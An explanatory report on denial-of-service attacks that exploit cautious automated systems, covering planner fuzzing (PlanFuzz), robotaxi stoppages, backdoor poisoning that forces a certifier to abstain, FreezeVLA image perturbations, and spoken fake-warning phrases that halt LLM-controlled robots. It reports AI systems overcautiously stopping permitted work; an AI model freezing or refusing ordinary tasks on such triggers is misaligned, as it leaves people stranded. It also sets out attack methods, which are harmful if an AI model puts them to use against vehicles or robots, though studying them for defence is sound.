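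Stability is also a weaker property than safety. The bounds allow a long outage if enough good connection follows, but the vehicle can leave its lane in the meantime. With a = 0.5 and no link, an error of 10 centimetres grows to 50 in about 3.2 seconds. If the vehicle has only 50 centimetres of room, one outage of that length is too long, even if the link works perfectly afterwards.

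## How can a cautious system be made to stop?

An automated vehicle can fail to move even when its sensors work, its list of objects is accurate and its plan arrives on time, because the plan is to wait. An attacker who arranges the surroundings to produce that plan is carrying out a semantic denial of service, which exploits how the software interprets a scene rather than how long it takes to process it.

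An attacker can make a cautious vehicle stop by exploiting its safety rules. Designers can't be sure that a pedestrian at the kerb will stay there, so they make the vehicle keep its distance and stop when the risk is unclear. A stricter rule prevents more collisions, but it also stops the vehicle in more harmless scenes, and an attacker needs to create only one of them. Relaxing the rule avoids some of these unnecessary stops but lets the vehicle drive closer to real dangers.

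Companies have good reason to choose the stricter rule. Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Too Afraid to Drive*, argue that one fatal crash can ruin a company's reputation or close its business, so commercial planning software probably errs towards caution. This is a hypothesis, because they could examine only open-source planners. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), which tested eight autopilots, also reports "irrational overcaution policies" and notes that testing work rarely addresses them. Stopping can also be dangerous. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) describes a robotic cart that hesitated while crossing a road and delayed a fire crew on its way to an emergency.

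### Testing planners with ordinary objects

Wan and colleagues built PlanFuzz, a program that searches planning software for harmless scenes in which the vehicle stops or gives up a manoeuvre. Their attacker can introduce only ordinary things, such as cardboard boxes, parked bicycles, pedestrians and other cars, and these must obey traffic rules and stay out of the vehicle's way. A box directly in front of the vehicle doesn't count, because any driver would stop for it.

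The search needs a definition of when the vehicle should keep going, which Wan and colleagues call a planning invariant. Each invariant specifies a driving situation, conditions on the surrounding objects, and what the vehicle must do if all the conditions hold. For example, a vehicle following a lane must not stop if stationary objects are outside the lane, pedestrians are off the road and not heading for it, and other vehicles are behind or in lanes that don't matter. If the vehicle stops anyway, PlanFuzz has found a flaw.

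PlanFuzz adds random objects to a recorded scene, moves any that break the conditions to the nearest permitted place, and runs the planner. It then measures how close the planner came to stopping the vehicle, for example by how much the free width exceeded the minimum. It keeps the scenes that came closest to a stop, varies them and repeats the process. Without that measurement, the search could use only whether the vehicle had stopped, and most scenes would not help it select what to try next.

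The team tested the planners from Baidu's Apollo 3.0, Apollo 5.0 and Autoware in eight driving situations. They found nine vulnerabilities. Seven were in Apollo, and all seven affected both versions.

| Situation | Planner | Harmless trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a lane | Apollo | Objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
| Following a lane | Autoware | Objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
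| Following a lane | Autoware | Vehicles moving in other lanes | Emergency stop |
| Changing lanes | Apollo | A car following closely | Vehicle stays in its lane and may never arrive |
| Using the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle | Apollo | Something parked beyond the obstacle | Permanent stop |
| Using the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle | Apollo | An object off the road | Permanent stop |
| Traffic lights | Apollo | A pedestrian standing off the road | Permanent stop |
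| Traffic lights | Apollo | A pedestrian leaving the junction | Emergency stop, possibly permanent |
| Stop sign | Apollo | Bicycles parked off the road | Permanent stop |

Only one of the nine, in which an off-road object prevents Apollo from using the oncoming lane, was probably a programming mistake. The others came from overcautious thresholds or overcautious judgements of other road users' intentions. At a stop sign, for example, Apollo waited for vehicles and bicycles that had arrived first. It counted any bicycle within 5 metres of a lane as waiting its turn, so it also waited for parked bicycles.

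PlanFuzz took 46 seconds on average to find each flaw, while a general-purpose testing tool found none of them in 24-hour runs. The comparison favours PlanFuzz somewhat, because every starting scene was one from which PlanFuzz had already succeeded. PlanFuzz relied on the planner's code, which is public for Apollo and Autoware. An attacker would have to find a commercial planner's thresholds by trial and error.

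In the main tests, the planner received the exact position of every object. To check whether the attacks also work with ordinary sensing, the team ran the complete driving software in a simulator for three of the flaws, and all three attacks worked. A vehicle running Autoware stopped about 10 metres before two cardboard boxes and was still there half an hour later. The team also drove a real car by hand along a marked lane in a car park, past a box and a rubbish bin, and ran Autoware on the lidar recordings. The planner returned a stop decision for every frame. Real sensor data can therefore trigger the stop decision, although the software never controlled the car.

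### How an empty lane counts as blocked

Apollo's flaw in lane following comes from how it calculates whether the vehicle can fit. The software starts with the lane's edges as the limits of the space it can use. It adds a 0.4-metre buffer to the lane-facing side of each stationary object, and if the buffer reaches into the lane, it moves the limit inwards to match. If the vehicle, by default 2.11 metres wide including mirrors, doesn't fit in the remaining width, the software treats the lane as blocked.

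Suppose a lane is w metres wide and an object stands g metres outside each edge, with g less than 0.4. The remaining width is

w − 2 × (0.4 − g)

Wan and colleagues give 2.7 metres as the minimum lane width in urban areas. In a lane that wide, objects 5 centimetres outside each edge leave 2.7 − 0.7 = 2.0 metres by the software's calculation. This is less than the 2.11 metres it requires, so it treats the empty lane as blocked. On a single-lane road, the vehicle has no other way forward and stops permanently.

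The gap between the objects is 2.8 metres, which would leave the vehicle about 35 centimetres on each side. The vehicle stops because this is about 5 centimetres less than the required buffer of 40 centimetres. That buffer isn't absurd at full speed, but Apollo applied it at any speed, and a human driver would have slowed down.

The same arithmetic shows that this flaw appears only under limited conditions. Objects outside the lane can take at most 0.4 metres from each side, so they can't block a lane wider than 2.91 metres. In a 2.7-metre lane, two evenly placed objects block the way only if each is within about 10 centimetres of the lane's edge. This would seldom happen by chance, so a developer could log many test miles without discovering the flaw. Autoware's margin was much larger, at 1.2 metres, so objects beside the road could block single lanes up to 4.35 metres wide, which includes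 most ordinary roads.

### Fixes, and planners since 2022

A patch could fix the probable programming mistake. Wan and colleagues are more cautious about fixing the other eight flaws, because developers may have chosen those margins to prevent collisions. They suggest margins that change with conditions, such as smaller margins at low speed, but they did not design or test such a rule.

Autoware's newer software has more detailed margins than the tested version. The documentation for its *Avoidance module for static objects* lists a preferred side margin of 0.3 metres, a minimum of 0.2 metres, and a minimum of 0.7 metres for parked vehicles. The tuning guide explains how to change the preferred margin for each type of object, and reduces it from 0.5 to 0.3 metres for a small vehicle. With a 0.3-metre margin on each side, a vehicle 2.11 metres wide needs a gap of 2.71 metres, so it would fit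 between the boxes in the example. Between parked vehicles, it would need 3.51 metres. These calculations cover only the avoidance module, and another module can still stop the vehicle if an object is too close to the planned path.

Autoware was still very cautious in recent tests. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), it passed a stopped vehicle that partly blocked the lane in 84 simulated cases without a collision, but kept an excessive distance in 67% of them. The flaws in Apollo 5.0 were also present in 6.0, the latest version when Wan and colleagues wrote. In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) have since found 520 hazardous behaviours in Apollo with 15 root causes, but this doesn't show whether the 0.4-metre buffer is still there.

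More caution doesn't always make a vehicle less available. *FixDrive* (2025) reports that Apollo sometimes failed to overtake a stationary vehicle because it had driven too close behind it. When the researchers made Apollo keep a longer following distance, it had room to pull out and finished the trip. Some stoppages therefore result from poor planning, and developers can remove them without giving up any safety.

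### People who block robotaxis

A person can stop a cautious vehicle by standing in front of it. In simulated tests, *SimADFuzz* (2024) recorded a vehicle getting stuck behind a motionless pedestrian because it failed to change lanes. Human drivers have exploited the same caution for years. Wan and colleagues cite a report that Waymo's vehicles struggled to pull away from stop signs because passing drivers took advantage of them.

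In July 2023, activists in San Francisco disabled empty Waymo and Cruise robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. The method required no technical knowledge, and the vehicles stayed where they were until somebody removed the cones.

Blocking an occupied vehicle is more serious. SFist, a San Francisco news site, relays a *New York Times* account of a January 2026 attack in which a man punched the windows of a Waymo carrying three passengers and shouted at them for giving money to a robot. The passengers called the company's support line and were told to stay inside. Nobody could take the wheel, and the company didn't drive the vehicle remotely. After six minutes the man moved far enough away for the vehicle to leave by itself, and the police arrived later.

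One of the passengers said that riders deserve more safety than this and stopped using Waymo at night. His complaint is the main argument for letting a vehicle drive away from an attack. If a vehicle never moves when a person is near, an attacker who knows this can trap its passengers by standing close to it, and may break a window before the police arrive.

But a vehicle that pushes past an attacker may injure him or a bystander. To push past people only when justified, its software would have to distinguish an attacker from a frightened person seeking help or a police officer knocking on the glass. People could also exploit the new rule by surrounding the vehicle to make it drive off. And staying put doesn't always leave passengers worse off. Another rider told the newspaper that five people on e-bikes had surrounded his Waymo in Los Angeles and tried to open its doors. He felt safer than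 he would have with a human driver, partly because the cameras were recording and a driver might have panicked and made him hand over his wallet.

A modest change would let the vehicle search harder for a clear way out, including by reversing, while still forbidding it to touch anyone. This would help against one man at the window but not against a crowd. Forcing a way through is much harder to justify, because the vehicle might kill someone based on a guess about their intentions.

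### Verifiers that abstain

Learned systems often have a safeguard that rejects predictions that may be unreliable. One such safeguard, a certifier, tries to prove that no change to the input within a small, stated limit would alter the model's prediction. If the proof fails, the system abstains and a fallback, such as a simpler model or a person, makes the decision.

Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, showed that an attacker can trigger this fallback. For every 100 clean images in a model's training data, they added one with a small white square and a random label, so that the model couldn't learn a stable answer for images with the square. In one test on handwritten digits, the certifier still approved 97.2% of predictions on ordinary images, but its approval rate fell to 33.8% on images with the square.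 The largest drop in the paper was 95 percentage points.

The certifier was often right to abstain, because the model's accuracy on images with the square had collapsed too. The harm lies in how often the system then needs its fallback. Lorenz and colleagues write the average cost per case as

cost of model + a × cost of fallback

where a is the share of cases in which the system abstains. They estimate that a person takes about a thousand times as long as a model to classify something. If an office receives 10,000 cases a day and abstains on 2% of them, its staff have 200 to review. At 60% they have 6,000, and the queue grows every day.

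Other safeguards have similar weaknesses. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) describes altered inputs that make a system pass a case to the wrong decision-maker. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) shows that attackers can block a user's legitimate requests by triggering false alarms in a language model's safety filter.

### Freezing a robot with an image

Some robots run on vision-language-action models, which take a camera image and a written instruction and produce the robot's next movement. In *FreezeVLA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) altered images so that these models stopped acting whatever the instruction. They repeatedly searched for the instruction wordings that best resisted the freeze, then adjusted the image until it worked against those too.

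The attack changed each pixel's colour values by at most 4 steps out of 255. Across four sets of simulated tasks, it froze one model in an average of 95.4% of cases, another in 73.3% and the third in 59.8%, or 76.2% overall. Random noise of the same strength froze the first model in 8.3% of cases and the others in none. The attacker had to know the model's internals and control the image the model received, so these rates are weak evidence of how often holding up a poster in front of a robot would freeze it.

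FreezeVLA stops a robot without triggering a caution rule. It makes the robot's model produce the signal that normally ends a sequence of movements, or one that means "do nothing". This brings the end signal forward, whereas latency attacks on language models delay it to create more work. A frozen robot can look as if it has finished its task or is on standby, so its operators may be slow to notice the attack. Because the robot stays still, its view doesn't change, which helps the altered image keep it frozen.

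### Phrases that sound like warnings

In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) tested an attack that needs no knowledge of the model. They simulated a household robot controlled by a language model that received a picture of the room, a task and a transcript of nearby speech. They then inserted short phrases that sounded like safety warnings into the transcript. In a real home, an attacker might play such phrases through a hidden loudspeaker.

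A single warning using the most effective phrases stopped the robot in 38% to 74% of trials, depending on which of four models controlled it. Three different warnings stopped it in 79% to 98%. The often-quoted 98.3% is the highest of these results and comes from one model. For three of the four models, repeating the same phrase three times worked less well than using it once. Steinberg and Gal suggest that the models treat different warnings as independent evidence of one emergency, but the warnings weren't independent, because they all came from the same loudspeaker. Warnings about something the camera would have shown, such as a spill on the floor, rarely worked.

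The paper attributes the stops to the models' readiness to follow safety instructions, but later safety training seems to have little effect. A version of one model with that training largely removed had a stop rate of 14.5%, compared with 13.8% for the original.

They also tried giving the models different standing instructions. The table shows the rate of complete stops, averaged over the four models, and the range across models for the rate of any disruption. Disruptions include complete stops, false alarms to a human, and pauses to acknowledge the warning.

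| Instruction | Complete stops | Any disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Trust what you hear | 67.6% | 45–96% |
| Become cautious but don't stop | 24.2% | 25–100% |
| React only to several warnings within five seconds | 9.1% | 5–87% |
| Check the warning against the picture | 30.6% | 11–86% |
| Ignore what you hear | 11.7% | 5–98% |

The second instruction, graded caution, prevented many complete stops, but under it one model was disrupted in every trial. That model stopped completely in 45% of trials, and in the rest it acknowledged the warning or raised a false alarm instead of doing its task. It also stalled fairly often without an attack, so the highest figures overstate the phrases' effect. Telling models to ignore speech worked well for some, but all four models then responded to fewer than 7% of genuine spoken hazards. Requiring several warnings has a weakness, since an attacker can send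 several.

### Why limits on work don't help

None of these attacks relies on making the system do extra computation. Two boxes beside a lane add two objects to a list that may hold hundreds, and a frozen robot's model produces less output than usual. Gu and colleagues therefore class FreezeVLA and the halting phrases as denial of action. The attacks never reach a cap on candidate boxes, tracks or tokens, and every result arrives within its time limit.

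The certifier is a partial exception. Abstaining takes no extra work, but the cases it abstains on can overload a slow fallback. Limiting how many cases the fallback accepts would protect it, but the rejected cases would still have no decision.

A monitor for these attacks has to measure progress, for example by timing how long the vehicle has been stationary with a clear path ahead. Deciding whether the path is clear requires much the same judgement that failed, so the monitor should use different rules or sensors.

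### Slow passage, timeouts and human confirmation

The most promising defence against the lane-blocking attack is to let the vehicle pass slowly. Suppose the side margin were 20 centimetres plus 2 centimetres for each metre per second of speed. The vehicle would keep a margin of 40 centimetres at 36 km/h, but could pass between the boxes in the earlier example at up to 26 km/h. If the attacker moved the boxes to the lane's edges, the vehicle could still pass at 17 km/h. To stop it, the attacker would have to push each box almost 10 centimetres into the lane, where the boxes would obstruct other drivers, who would notice them and might remove them.

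These numbers are only illustrative, and a safe rule would also have to allow for errors in the measured positions. Driving past slowly works better for boxes than for people, because a pedestrian can step out at any moment, and a vehicle that creeps towards someone standing in front of it eventually has to stop or touch them.

Timeouts have a mixed record. Apollo had several at stop signs, and two parked bicycles defeated them all. A better timeout would depend on why the vehicle is waiting. A vehicle waiting for another road user to take a turn can reasonably proceed after a while if its path is clear, but waiting doesn't make it safer to drive on when something is in the way.

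A person can settle cases that software can't, such as whether a bicycle has a rider. Autoware's *Avoidance design* includes an interface that lets a remote operator intervene in the vehicle's decisions. But the operator has to understand the scene from a distance. Wan and colleagues describe a Waymo that got stuck for more than ten minutes near traffic cones that weren't blocking the road. It called for remote help twice, which made the problem worse, and a roadside team had to come. Waymo didn't publish a cause, but Wan and colleagues suspect the planner because the display inside the vehicle showed the surroundings correctly.

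A robot that hears a warning should probably stop before seeking confirmation, since a real emergency may leave no time to ask. This keeps the protection, but an attacker can still cause a short stoppage each time. People who confirm alerts can also start to ignore them after repeated false alarms, and if many vehicles stop at once, there may not be enough remote assistants to respond. Steinberg and Gal recommend checking who is speaking before the words reach the model, or using a separate safety system, but they tested neither. A voice check would also reject a genuine warning from a visitor whose voice the robot doesn't know.

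## What have real stoppages of robotaxi fleets shown?

Large numbers of robotaxis stopped in traffic on three occasions between December 2025 and July 2026, twice in San Francisco and once in Wuhan, China. Published accounts attribute the stoppages to a power cut, a system failure and holiday traffic, and none describes an attack. The cases are still relevant to attacks because they show that the taxis in a fleet depend on the same staff and network link. An attacker who overloaded the staff or cut the link might stop a hundred taxis, while someone who puts a cone on a bonnet stops only one.

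### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo programs its robotaxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes the vehicle also sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it can go, and it waits at the junction until somebody answers.

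According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in requests for confirmation. The resulting backlog delayed some replies, and the waiting vehicles added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

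The California Public Utilities Commission asked for details, and Waymo (2026) replied that 829 of its vehicles were in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops that lasted two minutes or more and met the commission's definition, which covers vehicles that can't proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these stops the vehicle eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve it in the rest. Waymo adds that some of the stops were unrelated to dark traffic signals, and that the total may include stops caused by congestion or other drivers' erratic behaviour.

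Some accounts, including a summary by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), refer to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. That figure is probably the number of stops rather than vehicles, since 829 vehicles made 1,593 stops, about two each.

The city's transport agency also filed evidence, on behalf of the police, fire and emergency departments. Its *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The agency considers 42 an undercount because staff were too busy to record every incident. Together, the two filings give this sequence.

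| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | Some traffic lights are already dark, and Waymo's vehicles cross them without notable trouble |
| 2:18 pm | Firefighters set out for the substation, where they have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 pm | Waymo begins recalling vehicles because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual number |
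| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo, which delays its arrival by 40 minutes |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6–8 pm | Reports to the city reach their peak |

The reports peaked after Waymo had suspended the service. A suspension prevents new trips, but it doesn't clear the requests already waiting or take the vehicles off the street.

Waymo also runs a telephone hotline for police, firefighters and other first responders, and its callers had to wait too. Between about 3 and 8 pm, the city's emergency dispatchers called it 31 times and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on the line, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers were also handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day, so Waymo's shortage of staff took up their time when the city needed them for other work.

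Both filings come from interested parties, and neither is a finding by the commission. Waymo argues that the event raises no safety issue for the commission to address, while the city wants stricter planning rules. The two parties also differ on some facts. Waymo knows of two vehicles that first responders moved by hand, and the city's records show at least four.

The blackout was a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several systems at once. It knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic lights, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo attributes the late replies to the backlog, so it is unclear how much lost connections contributed.

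### How a short surge becomes a long queue

An example with invented numbers shows how such a backlog grows. Suppose the remote assistants can together clear 80 requests a minute, and a blackout raises demand to 120 a minute for 20 minutes. The backlog at the end is

(120 − 80) × 20 = 800

If the assistants answer requests in order of arrival, they need 800 / 80 = 10 minutes to reach the last one. A vehicle whose request arrived halfway through the surge waits five minutes.

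The queue also outlasts the surge. If demand then falls to 60 a minute, the assistants reduce the backlog by only 20 a minute and need another 40 minutes to clear it. If demand falls only to 76 a minute, they need 200 minutes. This may partly explain why San Francisco's reports peaked so late.

The real numbers were probably smaller. Even if every crossing had needed a check, 7,000 crossings over 11 hours would average about 11 a minute. It is uncertain how many assistants Waymo had. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives declined to give the ratio of remote operators to vehicles, according to SFCTA. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the company employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide. That is one for every 43 vehicles if all 70 work at once, which seems unlikely for a service that runs day and night.

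A queue can become slow even when average demand is below capacity. Requests arrive irregularly, so an average of 76 a minute includes some minutes with 90. The assistants catch up in quieter minutes, but they have less time to do so as the average approaches their capacity of 80. They also can't use idle time to work on requests that haven't arrived yet. The simple queue formula given earlier for computer servers, 1 / (capacity − load), gives these averages for a capacity of 80.

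| Requests per minute | Average time to an answer |
|---|---|
| 40 | 1.5 seconds |
| 60 | 3 seconds |
| 76 | 15 seconds |
| 79 | 60 seconds |

A 4% rise in requests, from 76 to 79, quadruples the delay. At 80 or more, the delay has no stable average, and the queue keeps growing for as long as demand stays that high. The formula treats the whole staff as one extremely fast assistant, so the times in the table are too short for a real team, but a real team's delays also rise steeply near capacity.

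An operator can employ far fewer assistants than vehicles because the vehicles normally need help at different times. In a blackout, hundreds need help at once. An attacker would want a similar surge in requests, but a small one might be enough on an evening when the assistants were already busy. An attacker could also cause requests that take longer to answer. If each took one and a half times as long, the capacity in the example would fall from 80 requests a minute to about 53, and an ordinary load of 60 would make the queue grow.

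Answering requests for help in the order they arrive may also be the wrong approach in a traffic jam. Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular vehicles first. That is difficult if remote assistance treats each vehicle as a separate case.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, many vehicles from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped on main roads and elevated highways in Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at about 8:57 pm, according to *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* (Zhang, 2026). The police gave "system failure" as a preliminary explanation and reported no injuries.

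A traffic officer said 100 or more Baidu robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* reports. Passengers could open the doors, but some hesitated to get out because of heavy traffic, and local media reported that some were trapped for nearly two hours. Baidu had more than 1,000 driverless vehicles in the city, according to Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*, so perhaps a tenth of the local fleet stopped. Nobody has publicly explained why those vehicles stopped and the others apparently didn't.

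Some passengers had trouble reaching anyone for help. One pressed the emergency button several times and was cut off each time, then called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). Another passenger, quoted in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), described waiting ten minutes in a stopped car, then pressing the button and within seconds reaching an agent, who blamed a network fault.

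凤凰网科技's column *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), published 100 days after the event, gives the most specific explanation. It claims that the vehicles lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered their minimal-risk stop, and that several other cars then rear-ended stopped vehicles. The explanation fits what the agent told the passenger, but it is not an official finding. City officials promised on 2 April to publish the results of their investigation. In early September, FintecDaily reported that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause.

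If the column is right, the vehicles may all have behaved as programmed. Stopping after losing the link can be a sensible precaution for one vehicle on a quiet street, but a hundred vehicles stopping at once on fast roads become dangerous obstacles. An attacker who could interrupt the cloud service might cause the same kind of stoppage without touching a vehicle. More remote assistants would have helped in San Francisco, but they can't respond to a vehicle that has no connection.

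The service was unavailable for much longer than the vehicles were stuck. Baidu suspended Apollo Go throughout Wuhan the next day and resumed it in three districts in early August. FintecDaily describes the restart as a cautious trial on quieter roads outside the centre, and some customers still waited a long time without getting a car. A four-month suspension after one evening's stoppage suggests that an attacker who wanted to shut a service down might need to succeed only once.

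### The fourth of July, 2026

San Francisco's next large stoppage came after a fireworks display. ALT 98.7's *4th Of July Gridlock Causes Self-Driving Cars To Die* (2026), which relays an NBC News report, says that videos showed at least a dozen stationary Waymos. Crowds and unplanned road closures had slowed traffic so much that some vehicles ran out of charge and had to be towed. The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026) says that dozens of vehicles stalled and several ran out of charge, so most of them may still have had charge but been unable to move through the traffic.

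A robotaxi uses energy even when it isn't moving, because its sensors and computers stay on. In a hypothetical example, a vehicle that enters a traffic jam with 8 kilowatt-hours left and uses 2 kilowatts while stationary can wait four hours, or less if it needs some of that energy to reach a charger. A jam that lasts a whole evening could therefore drain a vehicle that set out with plenty of charge for its trip.

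A vehicle with an empty battery is also harder to deal with than one waiting for a remote assistant to answer. The assistant can't restart it, and the tow truck has to get through the jam that the vehicle is helping to cause. Someone who wanted to drain a fleet's batteries would have to hold up many vehicles for hours, so this seems less practical than overloading the assistants, unless the city's traffic is already causing most of the delay.

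### Fifty taxis on a dead-end street

In July 2025, a group of 50 people set out to overload Waymo's service. They went to what the organiser, software engineer Riley Walz, called San Francisco's longest dead-end street and all ordered a Waymo at the same time. *Road to nowhere* (Bedigan, 2025) relays the account of Walz, who revealed the prank in October. He called it the first "WAYMO DDOS", after distributed denial of service, in which traffic from many sources floods a network.

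Nobody got into the cars, which left after about ten minutes, and Waymo charged a $5 fee for each missed ride. The company eventually turned off all rides within two blocks until the next morning. This is Walz's account, and Waymo did not respond to a request for comment from Hong (2026) for *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos ordered onto the same*.

The prank kept 50 vehicles busy for ten minutes each. If every order incurred the fee, the prank cost $250 in total, which is a weak deterrent for a group that can split it 50 ways. Every order was valid, and Walz compared the effect to the end of a big concert, so a filter that only counted orders would have trouble distinguishing the prank from a concert crowd.

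Waymo's response kept more cars from joining the pile-up, but it also meant that nobody in those two blocks could get a ride that night, so the countermeasure lasted much longer than the prank. The harm was small, and by Walz's account the few human drivers who came along laughed and drove around the cars. The same number of taxis blocking the only road to a hospital would be more serious, but the prank is weak evidence of how Waymo would handle that. It tied up vehicles and road space, and nothing in Walz's account suggests that it strained the remote assistants.

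### What operators and regulators changed

After the blackout, Waymo set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. It can now also mark a region as having a blackout, so that vehicles there request confirmation less often. In the invented example, cutting demand during the surge from 120 requests a minute to 60 would prevent the backlog. To handle all 120, Waymo would need 50% more assistants already on duty when the power failed.

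The drawback is that the vehicles' software must handle dark junctions with less backup from these checks. The fix also applies only to blackouts, so some other event that disrupted many vehicles at once could still produce a surge, and the number of assistants would then matter again. Waymo told the March hearing that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but its representative couldn't say how many people it had added, according to KQED.

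California adopted new rules for automated vehicles on 28 April 2026, partly to carry out AB 1777, a 2024 state law. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises them. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and report when vehicles become immobilised. Local emergency officials can declare an area off limits, and companies must then direct their vehicles to leave it within two minutes. The DMV can limit the size of a company's fleet if public safety requires it.

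The rules also set training and other standards for remote staff. They treat remote drivers and remote assistants as separate categories, as Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains.

The 30-second limit is much shorter than a 53-minute call, but it applies to calls from first responders. The department's summary mentions no limit on how long a vehicle may wait for an assistant, and no minimum number of assistants for a given fleet size. In December, the backlog came from the vehicles' own requests. A faster hotline would have helped the city report blocked roads sooner, but it would not have prevented the blockages. An order to leave an area also does little to move a vehicle that is boxed in or has no charge.

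According to Digital Policy Alert, the emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, three days before the fireworks. KQED reported that city supervisor Bilal Mahmood, who had called for the hearing on the blackout, submitted a letter of inquiry about the new stoppage.

San Francisco's agencies had asked for more in their February filing. They want companies to write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets, test the plans in exercises with the city, and update them as the fleets grow. They also want data on where vehicles stop and for how long, which Waymo treats as confidential. Matching the plans to fleet size seems justified, since Waymo says its confirmation checks dated from early deployment and needed refining to match its current scale.

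China acted more abruptly. Three ministries ordered local authorities to inspect their road-test programmes, according to Reuters' *Robotaxi Incident Prompts China to Recheck Smart Car Road Tests* (2026), and by the end of April the government had suspended new robotaxi licences, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026). FintecDaily reports that Baidu changed its terms of service in August to list network failures, power failures and hacking as known risks that customers accept when they order a ride.

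According to the 100-day column, a draft national standard requires a vehicle to respond reasonably using its own systems when its connection is unstable or its remote assistance has failed. This requirement goes further than California's rules. It would cover a lost connection like the one the column describes in Wuhan, and perhaps a remote assistant who answers too late. Its value depends on what counts as reasonable, because stopping in the middle of a fast road is also a response that a vehicle can make using its own systems.

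## How can a public decision system be put out of service?

Like a robotaxi company, a public body can run short of people to answer questions. It can also lose its website, its records or the model that sorts its cases. Who has to wait depends on which of these fails.

| Point of failure | What an attacker exhausts or disables | Who waits |
|---|---|---|
| Public portal | Network capacity, or the machines that connect the site to the internet | People who haven't applied yet and may miss a deadline |
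| Data and computers | Records, log-ins and the servers that hold them | Everyone with an open case, including those who applied on time |
| Model that sorts or scores cases | Computing time, or the model's ability to give an answer | Officials who rely on it, and the people whose cases they handle |
| Officials who review its output | Working hours | People whose cases need a human decision |

Two well-known portal failures involved a census and a public consultation rather than decisions about individuals. But a benefits website connects to the internet in the same way and can fail for the same reasons.

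### A small attack on the Australian census

On the evening of 9 August 2016, millions of Australian households tried to fill in their census forms, and the website and telephone service failed many of them. Parliament of Australia's *The conduct of the 2016 census*, a chapter from a Senate inquiry, reports that four network floods that day hit the site, which the Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) had hired IBM to run.

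IBM's main defence was a plan called Island Australia. During an attack, the site's two internet providers, Telstra and Nextgen, would block all traffic from abroad. This suited a census better than it would suit most websites, because only people in Australia on census day had to fill in the form. IBM switched on the block during the second attack, which came in the morning, and it seemed to work. A third attack caused no outage. At about 7 pm, households were submitting 7,167 forms a minute. The fourth attack began at 7:28 pm, and the site was down five minutes later.

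The attack was small, at an estimated 1.5 gigabits a second. Vocus, which carried traffic to Nextgen, recorded a peak of only 563 megabits a second on its link from Singapore. IBM said the attack got in because nobody had closed that link. Nextgen replied that it had used the same settings IBM had tested successfully four days earlier, and that attack traffic had also come through Telstra. The committee also heard that Nextgen had warned IBM that its list of foreign addresses was incomplete.

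The flood started so many new sessions that the router on the Nextgen side ran out of memory. IBM had a second router on the Telstra side, and either one could have carried all the genuine traffic alone. But when IBM restarted the routers, the Telstra one came back without its settings, leaving only the Nextgen route, which was full of attack traffic. IBM took an hour and 20 minutes to restore the Telstra route.

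Meanwhile, a monitoring screen seemed to show a burst of data leaving the site, and some IBM staff concluded that someone might be stealing census data. The screen was supposed to show the traffic for each minute. During the attack, the figures arrived at irregular intervals, but the software still displayed each one as a single minute's traffic, so five minutes of steady traffic would look like a fivefold jump.

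IBM had the site working again at 10:26 pm, but the ABS kept it closed until 2:29 pm on 11 August while it investigated the apparent leak and made sure that the site could withstand another attack. The public had no online form for about 43 hours. The attack and the failed restart caused less than three hours of this, and the ABS's decision to keep the site closed caused the other 40. Keeping it closed that night was reasonable, since nobody can undo a leak of census data. But the ABS and IBM established in the early hours of 10 August that no data had been lost, so most of the closure was for checking and improving the defences.

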